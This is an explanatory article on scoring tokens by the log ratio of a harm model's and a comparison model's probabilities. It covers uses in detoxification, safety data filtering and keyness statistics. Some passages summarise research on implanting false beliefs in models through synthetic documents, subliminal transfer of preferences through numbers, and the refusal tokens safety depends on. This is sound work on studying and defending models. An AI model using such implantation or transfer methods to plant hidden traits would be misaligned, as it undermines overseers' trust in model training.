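# How reliably do likelihood contrasts between two models show which words make a text harmful?

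## What a likelihood contrast measures and what it is asked to find

A likelihood contrast compares how probable two language models find each word or word-part of a text. A piece scores high when it is much more probable under the first model than under the second. In work on harmful text, the first model, or *harm model*, is one that researchers have trained on toxic comments or dangerous answers, or one that lacks safety training. The second, or *comparison model*, is an ordinary, safety-trained or non-toxic model. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used these scores to steer text generation away from toxic wording, rewrite offensive sentences, label data for content filters and remove unsafe material from training sets. In many of these uses, they take a high score to mark the harmful part of the text. This interpretation needs justification, because the calculation includes no measure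 of harm.

### Scoring a text that already exists

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to "your" and "that". Real models assign these probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. The German word "Energieinhalt", for instance, becomes three tokens.

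To score an existing text, we feed it to the model and record the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, whether or not that token was its best guess. If the best guess after "So long and thanks for" is "all" but the text has "your", we record the probability of "your" and make the next prediction from "So long and thanks for your". The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook uses the term *teacher forcing* for always giving the model the correct preceding tokens instead of its own guesses. Models are normally trained this way, with the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability as the loss on that token.

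A likelihood contrast does this twice, once with each model, and subtracts:

$$s_t = \log p_H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $H$ is the harm model and $C$ is the comparison model. The score is a *log ratio*, the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under $H$ to its probability under $C$. Zero means the token is equally probable under both. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means it is twice as probable under the harm model, and 2.30 means it is ten times as probable.

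By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. So the scores add up to something with a name of its own, the log likelihood ratio of the text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t = \log \frac{p_H(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p_C(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

If the text is a reply to a prompt, both models get the prompt first and only the reply receives scores.

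Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and it replies, "Ask a grown-up, you utter clown." This table applies the real calculation to made-up probabilities.

| Token | Probability under $H$ | Probability under $C$ | Score $s_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.30 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| grown | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| -up | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| , | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
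| you | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| utter | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 3.69 |
| clown | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Whole reply | | | 8.88 |

The reply is about 7,200 times as probable under the harm model as under the comparison model, and the token scores together account for that whole ratio. The large score falls on "utter", while "clown", the actual insult, gets almost nothing. This is because hardly anything except an insult can follow "you utter", so an insult is already probable under both models before "clown" appears.

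In general, a word's score depends on everything before it, so a high score tends to mark the point where the two models' predictions diverge, which need not be the point a reader finds offensive. For the same reason, the scores describe the text only as it stands. If "utter" were deleted, the score of "clown" would probably go up, because "Ask a grown-up, you" leaves many polite continuations open. One therefore can't calculate the total for the shortened reply by subtracting 3.69 from the original total.

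### Evidence about resemblance

Forensic linguists use a likelihood ratio of the same form to assess who wrote a text. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) explains that the odds that the prosecution's hypothesis is true, after the linguistic evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The linguist supplies the ratio, and those earlier odds come from the rest of the case. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) adds that the numerator measures how similar the pieces of evidence are, and the denominator measures how typical that evidence is of the relevant population. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of shared authorship if everyone in that population writes the same way.

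For two language models, the summed score measures the strength of the evidence that the text came from $H$ rather than $C$. In most applications both hypotheses are false, because a person or a third model wrote the text. The score then measures only how much more the text resembles the output of $H$ than that of $C$. Whether the output of $H$ is harmful, and how else it differs from that of $C$, are facts about the two models, so the score is connected to harm only through how they were made.

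*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential case, started with two copies of the language model GPT-2. It trained one further on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the other on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. It then used the ratio of the two models' probabilities to steer a third model as it wrote. "Toxic" in that ratio means whatever distinguishes the first set of comments from the second. In the paper's example, after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word. The difference between the two pronouns is a real signal of where the sentence is heading.

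The same kind of subtraction finds something different when the models and text change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for the tokens on which a safety-trained model's safe behaviour depends. It compares that model with its base, which has had no safety training, on the safety-trained model's own answers to harmful questions.

Comparing two models in this way is meant to cancel out whatever they have in common. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out when it does. They wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a model had not seen in training. The plain probability of a sequence was a poor guide (AUROC 0.626, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. So they trained a second model on sequences with some letters randomly replaced, and took the log ratio of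 the two models' probabilities. They treated each sequence as a mixture of background and meaningful parts (in ordinary text, they suggest, common function words and the rest) and showed that the background terms cancel in the log ratio if both models capture the background equally well.

That proviso matters a great deal for harmful text. If the harm model learned from forum comments and the comparison model from encyclopedia articles, the habits of forum writers do not cancel out. They remain in the score, and the score alone cannot distinguish forum slang from malice.

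### Three things a user may want to find

Someone who asks which words make a text harmful may want the words that hurt a reader, the words that determine a classifier's decision, or the words that would teach a model something dangerous if it trained on them. The boiled-egg reply is only a mild insult, but it is enough to show how these differ.

A reader objects to "clown", and perhaps to "grown-up", which treats an adult as a child. Replacing "clown" with "darling" removes most of the offence. A text's *harm-relevant content* is the words whose removal or change would make it less harmful to a competent reader. This is what most people have in mind when they look at a text with the high-scoring tokens coloured red. Sometimes no single word qualifies. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, give the example "Just talk like a white person", where each word is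 harmless on its own and the insult lies in what the advice implies.

Hallinan and colleagues used a toxic and a non-toxic model to find and replace words that make a text toxic. In one sentence, their system picked out "cotton" in a joke about having no time to pick it, a reference to slavery that two rival systems left in place. Human judges rated the system's rewrites less toxic than its rivals' about twice as often as they rated them more toxic. This result is encouraging, but it is evidence for the whole rewriting system, not for the likelihood contrast alone. The system first hides each word in turn and measures how far the two models' predictions for the gap diverge, so the hidden word itself doesn't affect the measurement. This step marks places where a toxic word could appear, and a later step, which adds a third model, determines whether the original word should be replaced.

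In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct way to get word-level labels for harmful chatbot replies. They fed the replies to an uncensored and a safety-trained version of one model and flagged the tokens whose probabilities differed by about 0.5 or more. They checked the results by hand and judged them not good enough to use, but they give no count of the errors. Their cut-off was on the plain difference in probability, which can miss rare words. For example, "utter" in the table is forty times as probable under the harm model, but the difference is only about 0.02. The result is a reason to check such labels before treating them as harm-relevant content, but it doesn't show how well the log ratio would have worked.

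The words that drive a classifier's verdict are a different matter, because they depend on the classifier. A toxicity classifier is a program that rates how harmful a text is. *SafeLLM* (2025) measures a token's contribution in the obvious way, by deleting it and recording how far the toxicity rating falls. A classifier that met "clown" mostly in insults during training might respond to that word alone and let "grown-up" pass. Another might respond to "you utter". Neither $p_H$ nor $p_C$ contains any information about which of these classifiers is in use, so a likelihood contrast can agree with the verdict only as a matter of fact, which tests of faithfulness have to establish. (The exception is a classifier whose verdict is simply the summed log ratio. There the scores do add up to the verdict, although deleting a word still changes the scores of the words after it.)

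Suppose the reply ends up in the training data for another chatbot. That chatbot could learn that a question deserves mockery, and the token it learns this from may well be "Ask", where the reply turns away from the egg. The best evidence for likelihood contrasts comes from filtering such tokens out of training data. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored tokens with the $s_t$ above, using a model trained on harmful answers as $H$ and one trained on useful answers as $C$. Their data held about 90,000 ordinary and 22,000 harmful prompts with responses. They dropped the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on the rest. On two safety benchmarks, a judge model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on all the tokens in 89% and 88% of cases. When a random tenth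 was dropped instead, the figures were 53% and 65%.

So the high-scoring tokens did teach something unsafe as a large batch, but it doesn't follow that each one mattered or that a reader would object to it. In a separate analysis of how training shifted the model's predictions, Li and colleagues found the largest shifts towards unsafe behaviour in the first few tokens of a reply, where the model starts to comply instead of refusing. Later tokens with large shifts ranged from "crime" to words that seemed innocuous.

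Even a careful reader would miss some of what a model learns from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They distinguish tokens that are *about* a field from tokens that improve a model's ability in it, and their filter, a trained classifier, uses the first kind as a substitute for the second. This worked very well. Their largest model trained on filtered data was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But they acknowledge that highly influential tokens could get past the filter because they don't look medical.

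*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports an extreme case. A model prompted to love cats, or another animal, wrote out number sequences. Training a second copy of the model on such numbers can pass the preference on. The numbers had an average loss of 0.410 with the animal-loving prompt and 0.516 with the default prompt, so there is a likelihood contrast even though a reader would find no animal in the text. A contrast also doesn't guarantee that training on the text will change a model, since Hu and colleagues could sometimes recover the animal from a set of numbers that had failed to change the model trained on it.

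### Surface markers and the link to corpus linguistics

"Utter" could also score 3.69 partly because "utter clown" is a rather British phrase. If the harm model was trained on British football forums and the comparison model on American customer service text, part of the score would reflect dialect. A *surface marker* is a word or format that goes along with harmful text in the data without making a text harmful. Topic words, dialect forms and heading styles can all be surface markers, and the formula for $s_t$ has no term that separates them from harm-relevant content.

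Simple word counts can easily pick out words that are typical of a class of texts but don't give it the quality it is labelled for. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) ranks tokens by how strongly they favour one labelled class of texts over the others. In a collection labelled for politeness, "Thanks" is first on the polite list, which seems right. But "Why" is near the top of the impolite list, though asking why is not rude, and the list for the remaining class starts with "<" and "url", which are pieces of web markup.

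Corpus linguists have long made lists of this kind. They use the term *keyness* for how characteristic a word is of one collection of texts compared with another. If $H$ and $C$ ignored context and gave every word its relative frequency in their own training texts, $s_t$ would be the log ratio of two relative frequencies, which is itself a keyness measure. Neural models do use context, which can have odd effects, like the score that moved from "clown" to "utter". But in both methods the analyst compares two sources word by word, gets a ranking, and then has to explain why a word is at the top. Corpus linguists have learned over decades how such explanations go wrong, for instance when a large ratio comes from a handful of occurrences or from one unusual text.

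## Choosing the two models and computing the score

A likelihood contrast picks up every difference between its two models, so ideally they would differ only in how readily they produce harmful text. None of the usual pairs quite meets this standard, but some come much closer than others. The scoring formula also matters, because two reasonable ways of comparing the same probabilities can rank the same words in opposite orders.

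### What differs besides harm

In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues trained the comparison model on harmless comments from the same dataset as the toxic ones, so that both models would learn the same kind of writing. Their method multiplies the probability of each candidate word by $(p_C/p_H)^2$, so a word that is ten times as probable under the toxic model as under the comparison model keeps only a hundredth of its relative weight. Without steering, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52.0% of prompts. Steering reduced this to 12.8% with the non-toxic comment model as $C$, but only to 19.1% with plain GPT-2 as $C$. Using plain GPT-2 also made the text less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, was 52.0 instead of 32.4.

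Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to a less effective contrast. This makes sense because GPT-2 learned from general web text, so the toxic model differs from it in its comment-like style as well as its toxicity, and the subtraction penalises both.

Even in their better pair, the toxic training set is about a ninth of the size of the non-toxic one. Neither set includes comments that some annotators, but fewer than half, called toxic, so neither model learned from borderline wording. Subjects that attract abuse probably come up more often in the toxic set, which would raise the scores of their names even in a polite sentence.

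Comparing a toxic model with its ordinary base requires training only one model. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) includes this option, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses it. However, the score then also reflects the slang, spelling and subject matter of the toxic corpus. In *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024) used four collections to train their toxic models, one of which consists of tweets about the #MeToo movement. Words about sexual harassment would probably score high under a model trained on those tweets, even in a news report.

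The two models in each of their pairs also differ in size, with the ordinary model having between 6 and nearly 40 times as many parameters as the toxic one. Larger models are generally better at predicting names, facts and references to something many sentences earlier, so these words tend to get negative scores for reasons unrelated to harm. Steering can still work. At the strongest setting, Sun and colleagues cut the toxicity of one model's continuations from 61.1% to 27.3%. But steering only has to make the output less toxic overall, while someone reading the scores word by word needs each one to be right.

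The pair behind the best filtering results has a different weakness because its two training sets differ in topic and source as well as in harm. In their data-selection study, Li and colleagues trained the harm model on red-teaming dialogues, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They chose dialogues about crime, violence, abuse and offensive requests. They trained the comparison model on a small sample of OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. As a result, "burglary" might score high in an answer about home insurance.

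Both models started from the same base model, $B$, and this makes it possible to split the score in two:

$$s_t = \big[\log p_H(x_t) - \log p_B(x_t)\big] + \big[\log p_B(x_t) - \log p_C(x_t)\big]$$

(Here and below, all probabilities depend on the preceding text, which the notation leaves out.) The first bracket is the effect of the harmful training. The second is large when the useful training made the token less probable, so a token can get a high total just by being unlike OpenOrca. When Li and colleagues selected tokens with only the harm model, the chatbot they trained became safer but much less useful. With only the comparison model, it became more useful but no safer. So the information about harm seems to come from the first bracket, while the second mainly keeps ordinary tokens from being removed. Anyone with the base model can record the two brackets separately to see which one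 produced a high score.

Li and colleagues also used the harm model's own scores to improve it. They added the texts containing the highest-scoring tokens to its training data and retrained it, repeating the process once. On one safety benchmark, the finished chatbot's win rate against ordinary training rose from 87.5% to 93.8%, while on the other it stayed at about 89%. Adding randomly chosen texts instead brought no improvement. However, if the first harm model gives high scores to some surface marker, the selected texts will contain more of it, and retraining could strengthen the error.

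The largest difference between a safety-trained model and one without this training may be the tendency to refuse. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* subtracts the base model's probabilities from those of the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averages the result over many answers to harmful questions. The top ten tokens are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". These tokens are typical of refusals, and none of them is harmful. Such tokens do affect safety, since making the top 50 more probable in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with 50 random tokens had no such effect.

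The safety-trained model's habit of refusing affects the scores even of harmful answers that contain no refusal. Where the model would refuse, it gives any other word a low probability, so an answer that opens with "Sure" can get a very high score on that word. One could avoid this by ignoring the opening of every answer. Li and colleagues tried something similar in the data-selection study by leaving the first five tokens out of training. The resulting model was safer but less useful, because the openings of harmless answers also carry information.

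A safety-trained chat model also differs from its base model in format, tone and typical length, because it has been trained to hold a conversation. An uncensored chat model is a closer match because it shares those traits, though the two chat models still differ in refusals. Li and colleagues tried such a pair for labelling harmful tokens in chatbot replies before settling on another method.

If someone trains a model on dangerous documents and compares it with its base, the score will also reflect the documents' subject and layout. A harmless example shows how strong this effect can be. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared a model that had learned false claims about cake baking and Python code from synthetic documents with its base. They ran both models on unrelated web text and grouped the tokens that training had boosted most. One group contained baking words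 in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from headings in the training documents.

The topic words can show an investigator which subject a false claim is about, but not what is wrong with the claim. In another test, Kocher and colleagues examined a model that had learned 52 false claims about the automatic graders used to train chatbots. Their list of boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of these claims. It included "chocolate", for example, because one claim was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong.

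Models from different families make an even worse pair. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models from the Llama and Gemma families on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all 21 pairings, the contrast favoured Llama more for "Freedom" than for "Love". In one pairing, the token that most favoured Gemma was the double asterisk that starts bold text. A contrast between an uncensored Llama and a safety-trained Gemma would include these family differences as well as any effect of safety training.

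The cleanest design uses two models whose training data differ only in the texts being studied. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in one version of its method for finding which tokens carry information found only in the texts a model is meant to forget. One model is trained on the full dataset and the other on the same dataset without those texts. To find harmful words, both models would be trained on the same ordinary text, with harmful text added for only one of them. The ordinary text should match the harmful text in subject and style, or the score will also reflect differences in topic and register.

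### Shared tokens and comparable training

One can subtract one model's probability from another's only if both are for the same token at the same position. This is a problem when the models have different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts "grown-up" into "grown" and "-up" and the other into "gro" and "wn-up", the second model has no single probability to compare with the first model's probability for "grown". The methods of Sun and colleagues and of Kocher and colleagues therefore require a shared tokenizer. Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma by keeping only the tokens in both vocabularies.

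Scoring longer stretches of text makes it possible to compare models that use different tokenizers. *DataShield* (2026), a method for finding risky training data with several models at once, cuts the raw text into stretches of characters and assigns each model's tokens to every stretch they overlap. For a likelihood contrast, one can add up each model's log probabilities within a stretch and subtract one total from the other, which gives a score for a word or phrase instead of a token. A token that crosses a boundary counts in both stretches, so it is best to cut where both tokenizers have a boundary.

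Both models also need the same context, including any markers that separate the user's turn from the chatbot's. A base model that has rarely seen such markers may predict poorly just after them, which would distort the scores at the start of the reply.

Comparable training is harder to define. If the harm model has trained on a small dataset many times over, it may become overconfident, giving very high probabilities to a few words and very low ones to the rest. Unusual words then get strongly negative scores in any text. A simple check is to score harmless text that neither model trained on. If the average is far from zero, or common and rare words get systematically different scores, the models differ in something other than harm. This text should resemble the text under study, because some differences between the models appear only in certain kinds of text. Kocher and colleagues, for example,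 studied a model whose training included the false claim that graders prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. They found colour words among the boosted tokens only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

Neither model has to be large, and the training data can be modest. When Liu and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 for both comment models, steering worked at least as well as with the large version. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity substantially. Wan and colleagues got their best overall results with simple models that predict a word from the two or four words before it. These experiments measured steering and forgetting, so they don't show that small models score individual words accurately.

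### Four ways to compare the predictions

The table shows the four scores in common use. In the formulas, $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $\ell$ is a *logit*, the raw number a model computes for a token before converting all the numbers at that position into probabilities.

| Score | Formula at position $t$ | Signed? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | $\log p_H(x_t) - \log p_C(x_t)$ | Yes | The word that stands there |
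| Difference in probability | $p_H(x_t) - p_C(x_t)$ | Yes | The word that stands there |
| Divergence | $\sum_v p_H(v)\,\log\frac{p_H(v)}{p_C(v)}$ | No, never negative | The position |
| Difference in logits | $\ell_H(x_t) - \ell_C(x_t)$ | Yes, but the zero point shifts between positions | The word, relative to the alternatives there |

The sign of the score shows which model gives the word a higher probability. Wan and colleagues discard it by taking the absolute value of the difference in probability. In a search for harm, discarding it would put words typical of safe answers on the same list as words typical of harmful answers.

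Suppose token A has probability 0.60 under the harm model and 0.05 under the comparison model, while token B has 0.02 and 0.0002.

| | $p_H$ | $p_C$ | Difference in probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.48 |
| Token B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 4.61 |

B ranks first by log ratio because it is a hundred times as probable under the harm model as under the other model, while A is only twelve times as probable. A ranks far ahead by difference in probability because B, like "utter" in the boiled-egg reply, is too rare for a large difference.

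With the cut-off of 0.5 that Li and colleagues tried on chatbot replies, A passes and B fails. A token can pass only if at least one model gives it a probability of 0.5 or more, because the difference between the two probabilities can't exceed the larger one. Few insults reach that level, because the probability is split among alternatives such as "clown", "fool" and "idiot". Word endings, set phrases and the openings of standard refusals reach it easily.

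Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A common word with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28 has a difference of 0.02, slightly more than B's, although it is only 7% more probable under the harm model. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* uses no cut-off and instead reduces each word's weight by a factor that depends on this difference. With the paper's usual setting, B and the common word would both keep about 14% of their weight.

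The log ratio has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If the comparison model gave B a probability of 0.0004 instead of 0.0002, B's score would fall by 0.69. The same change of 0.0002 would barely change A's score. When Christian and colleagues ranked a whole vocabulary by log ratio, they ran into "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce as an answer.

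Christian and colleagues then compared eight scores using a model trained to have a known difference. They trained Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy", and checked whether each score ranked those words at the top of the vocabulary. When the prompts had the same chat format as in training, four scores ranked all ten there, but the plain log ratio did not. They preferred a version that multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Swapping the models only reverses its sign.

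That weighting suits a search through the vocabulary, where most candidates are words nobody would write. It is less suitable for scoring an existing text, where even the unlikely words were actually used. It gives A a score of 0.81 and B only 0.05, so a rare slur could end up near the bottom. It can also favour ordinary words, as in the comparison of Llama with Gemma, where "That" came second, after "Freedom". Ranking by a single model's probabilities has a similar fault. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tried this on fine-tuned models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, and common words such as "The" and "A" dominated.

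A floor under the probabilities is probably the better fix for scoring texts. One of the four successful scores treats every log probability below −10 as −10, a probability of about 0.000045. A token to which the two models give probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion then scores 0 instead of 6.91, while B keeps its 4.61. Liu and colleagues dealt with the same problem in steering by considering only words to which the original GPT-2 gave a reasonably high probability.

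The divergence, by contrast, is the average log ratio over all the words the harm model might write at that position, so it doesn't depend on which word is actually there. After "You are the", a harm model might give a high probability to "worst" and a comparison model to "best". The divergence is then high whichever of the two comes next. It is therefore useful for finding places where a harmful word could appear, as in the rewriting system MARCO, but it can't distinguish a harmful word from a harmless one in the same place.

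Giving the divergence a sign still doesn't make it a measure of the particular word in the text. To study how training affects a chatbot, Li and colleagues measured its divergence from a safe model and subtracted its divergence from a safety-degraded one. A positive result at a position means the chatbot's predictions there are closer to the degraded model's.

The difference in logits looks almost the same as the log ratio. To turn logits into probabilities, a model exponentiates them and divides by their sum, $Z = \sum_v e^{\ell(v)}$. So $\log p(x_t) = \ell(x_t) - \log Z$, and therefore

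$$\ell_H(x_t) - \ell_C(x_t) = s_t + \log Z_H - \log Z_C$$

The last two terms are the same for every candidate at a given position, so both scores rank those candidates in the same order. But those terms can differ between positions. If training raised every logit at one position by 3, the probabilities there would stay the same, but every token's logit difference would rise by 3. Kocher and colleagues avoid this problem by picking the most boosted tokens separately at each position. Someone who wants to rank the words of a text against each other should convert the logits to probabilities first.

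Such comparisons across texts matter in practice. In the data-selection study, Li and colleagues ranked all tokens in the dataset together and removed the top tenth. When they instead removed a tenth of the tokens from every text, the trained model was much less safe. A fixed share per text removes too few tokens from harmful texts and needlessly removes tokens from harmless ones.

### How the preceding words shift the credit

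All the scores so far use only the text to the left of a word, which is why "utter" took most of the credit for "clown" in the boiled-egg reply. In "You are the village idiot", the shift can be complete. Suppose that after "You are the", the harm model gives "village" a probability of 0.10 and the comparison model gives it 0.01. After "village", both give "idiot" a probability of 0.9. The scores are

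$$\log\frac{0.10}{0.01} = 2.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.9}{0.9} = 0$$

The log ratio assigns the entire score to "village" and zero to "idiot", the offensive word. Switching to any of the other three scores wouldn't reliably help. The difference in probability is also zero for "idiot", and the other two describe the position or add an arbitrary constant. The total for the phrase is still correct. Its probability is 0.09 under one model and 0.009 under the other, so its log ratio is 2.30.

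A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, which helps when a word's meaning depends on what follows. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. But masking may not help with "village idiot". If we hide "idiot", both models can predict it from "village". If we hide "village", the remaining text already shows that the sentence is an insult, and both models may give "village" the same probability. Both words then score close to zero, although the phrase is ten times as probable under the harm model. This can happen because masked scores don't generally add up to the log ratio of the text. Hiding both words together avoids the problem in this example.

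*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) uses the full context differently, to recover toxic Chinese words that writers have disguised as similar-sounding ones. It replaces a suspicious word with a candidate and compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences under one model. The comparison therefore includes the replacement's effect on the probabilities of later words. A likelihood contrast can include this effect too, by taking the difference between the summed log ratios of the original and edited sentences. Both models must be run again for every edit, and the result depends on the replacement, since changing "idiot" to "baker" tests something different from changing it to "fool".

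Reading order alone can change which word gets the credit. A pair of models that predict from right to left would reach "idiot" before "village" and would probably credit "idiot". Rathi and Radford built a classifier to find medical tokens by joining a left-to-right and a right-to-left model with 61 million parameters each. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would mean no errors), compared with 0.79 for a classifier built on a masked model with 395 million parameters. These results come from classifiers trained on labelled tokens, so they don't show that a two-way likelihood contrast would work equally well.

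A simpler remedy is to also mark the neighbours of a high-scoring token. Wan and colleagues include two tokens on either side because this helped remove whole phrases in early experiments. Rathi and Radford extend a medical label to adjacent tokens only if these also show some sign of medical content, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets a label. In the example, Wan and colleagues' rule would extend the mark from "village" to "idiot", but also to "are", "the" and the full stop.

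## Ranking words across many texts: what keyness statistics show about frequency

To rank words across thousands of scored texts, one has to combine each word's scores into a single number. A common word may have a hundred thousand scores and a rare one only two. Averaging the scores tends to fill the top of the list with rare words, while adding them up tends to fill it with common ones. Corpus linguists know both problems well from keyness statistics, which work in much the same way.

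### From token scores to word counts

The connection is easiest to see with two simple models that ignore context and give every word its relative frequency in their training texts. The harm model learned from a *target corpus*, the collection we want to describe, and the comparison model from a *reference corpus*, the collection we compare it with. If a word occurs $f_1$ times among the $n_1$ words of the target corpus and $f_2$ times among the $n_2$ words of the reference corpus, each occurrence gets the score

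$$s = \log\frac{f_1/n_1}{f_2/n_2}$$

All the occurrences have the same score, so their average is also $s$ and their sum over the target corpus is $f_1 s$. Corpus linguists also call $s$ the log ratio, and they usually take logarithms to base 2, so that an increase of one point means the ratio doubles.

This sum is related to *G²*, or log-likelihood, the most widely used keyness statistic. G² measures how strongly the counts suggest that the word's underlying frequency differs between the two kinds of text. If it didn't differ, we would expect the occurrences to divide in proportion to the sizes of the corpora, with $E_1 = n_1(f_1+f_2)/(n_1+n_2)$ in the target corpus and the remaining $E_2$ in the reference corpus. G² compares the real counts with these expected ones:

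$$G^2 = 2\left(f_1 \ln\frac{f_1}{E_1} + f_2 \ln\frac{f_2}{E_2}\right)$$

The fraction $f_1/E_1$ is the word's relative frequency in the target corpus divided by its relative frequency in both corpora together. So the first term in the brackets is itself a summed likelihood contrast, with a comparison model that learned from both corpora. The second term is the same thing for the reference corpus. (There is also a four-cell version of G², which adds similar terms for all the other words. It rarely changes the result much.)

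How close G² comes to $f_1 s$ depends on how large the difference in frequency is. Suppose the reference corpus is much larger than the target corpus. Then $E_1$ is almost exactly what the reference corpus alone would predict, and the second term in the brackets approaches $-(f_1 - E_1)$, which gives

$$G^2 \approx 2\,\big[f_1 s - (f_1 - E_1)\big]$$

For a word five times as frequent in the target corpus as in the reference corpus, this value of G² is almost equal to the summed contrast. For a word that is only 10% more frequent, it is about 9% of the summed contrast. Adding up likelihood contrasts therefore gives common words with slight differences even more weight than G² does. With ten times as much text and the same relative frequencies, both G² and the summed contrast are ten times as large, while the log ratio stays the same.

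### One common word and one slur

Suppose the target and reference corpora each contain a million words. "You" occurs 20,000 times in the target and 15,000 times in the reference. A slur occurs 50 times in the target and once in the reference.

| | "you" | Slur |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the target corpus | 20,000 | 50 |
| Count in the reference corpus | 15,000 | 1 |
| Log ratio (base 2) | 0.42 | 5.64 |
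| Odds ratio | 1.34 | 50.0 |
| Summed contrast (natural logarithms) | 5,754 | 196 |
| G² | 717 | 61 |

The *odds ratio* divides the word's odds in the target corpus, $f_1/(n_1-f_1)$, by its odds in the reference corpus. Sönning (2023) points out in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* that it is very close to the plain ratio of relative frequencies for any word that makes up less than a tenth of the text, which includes all ordinary vocabulary. The odds ratio, the log ratio and several similar measures also rank words in the same order.

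Using G² instead of the log ratio reverses the ranking, putting "you" far above the slur rather than far below it. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The log ratio is an *effect size*, which measures how large the difference is, and fifty times as many slurs is a larger difference than a third more uses of "you". G² is a *significance measure*, which shows how hard the difference is to explain by chance, and 5,000 extra occurrences of "you" are harder to explain that way than 49 extra slurs.

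The slur's log ratio depends heavily on its one occurrence in the reference corpus. With two occurrences there, the log ratio would be 4.64, and with none, we would be dividing by zero. R Documentation's *Compute best-practice keyness measures (corpora)* describes a common remedy, which is to add a half to each count and to the size of each corpus. The slur's log ratio is then 5.07 with one occurrence in the reference corpus and 6.66 with none. Adding or removing one occurrence of "you" would not visibly change that word's log ratio.

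Even after adding 0.5 to each count, a misspelling that occurs three times in the target corpus and never in the reference corpus gets a log ratio of 2.81, nearly seven times that of "you". Any large collection contains thousands of such words, and an unfiltered ranking by log ratio puts many of them near the top. Averaged likelihood contrasts have the same problem, because averaging over two or three occurrences does little to reduce the error in a model's estimates for unlikely words.

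### When the models use context

With neural models, each occurrence of a word gets its own score, and the word's average score is no longer the log ratio of its two relative frequencies. This can remove some misleading differences. Suppose the target corpus has more instances of "you" only because it contains more questions, and both models give "you" the same probability after "do", "are" and "can". Every "you" in those questions then scores zero, and the difference between the corpora appears in the scores of the words that open the questions.

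Context can also reveal differences that word counts don't show. "Clown" might be equally frequent in forum posts and circus reviews, giving it a log ratio of zero. But if it usually follows "you" in the posts and "the" in the reviews, a contextual harm model trained on the posts will give it a much higher probability after "you" than the comparison model does.

The simple models above give a word the same score everywhere, so its average is the same in any collection of texts. With contextual models, the average depends on the collection, and "clown" would have a high average in the forum posts and a low one in the reviews. A word list is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker also states which texts the scores come from.

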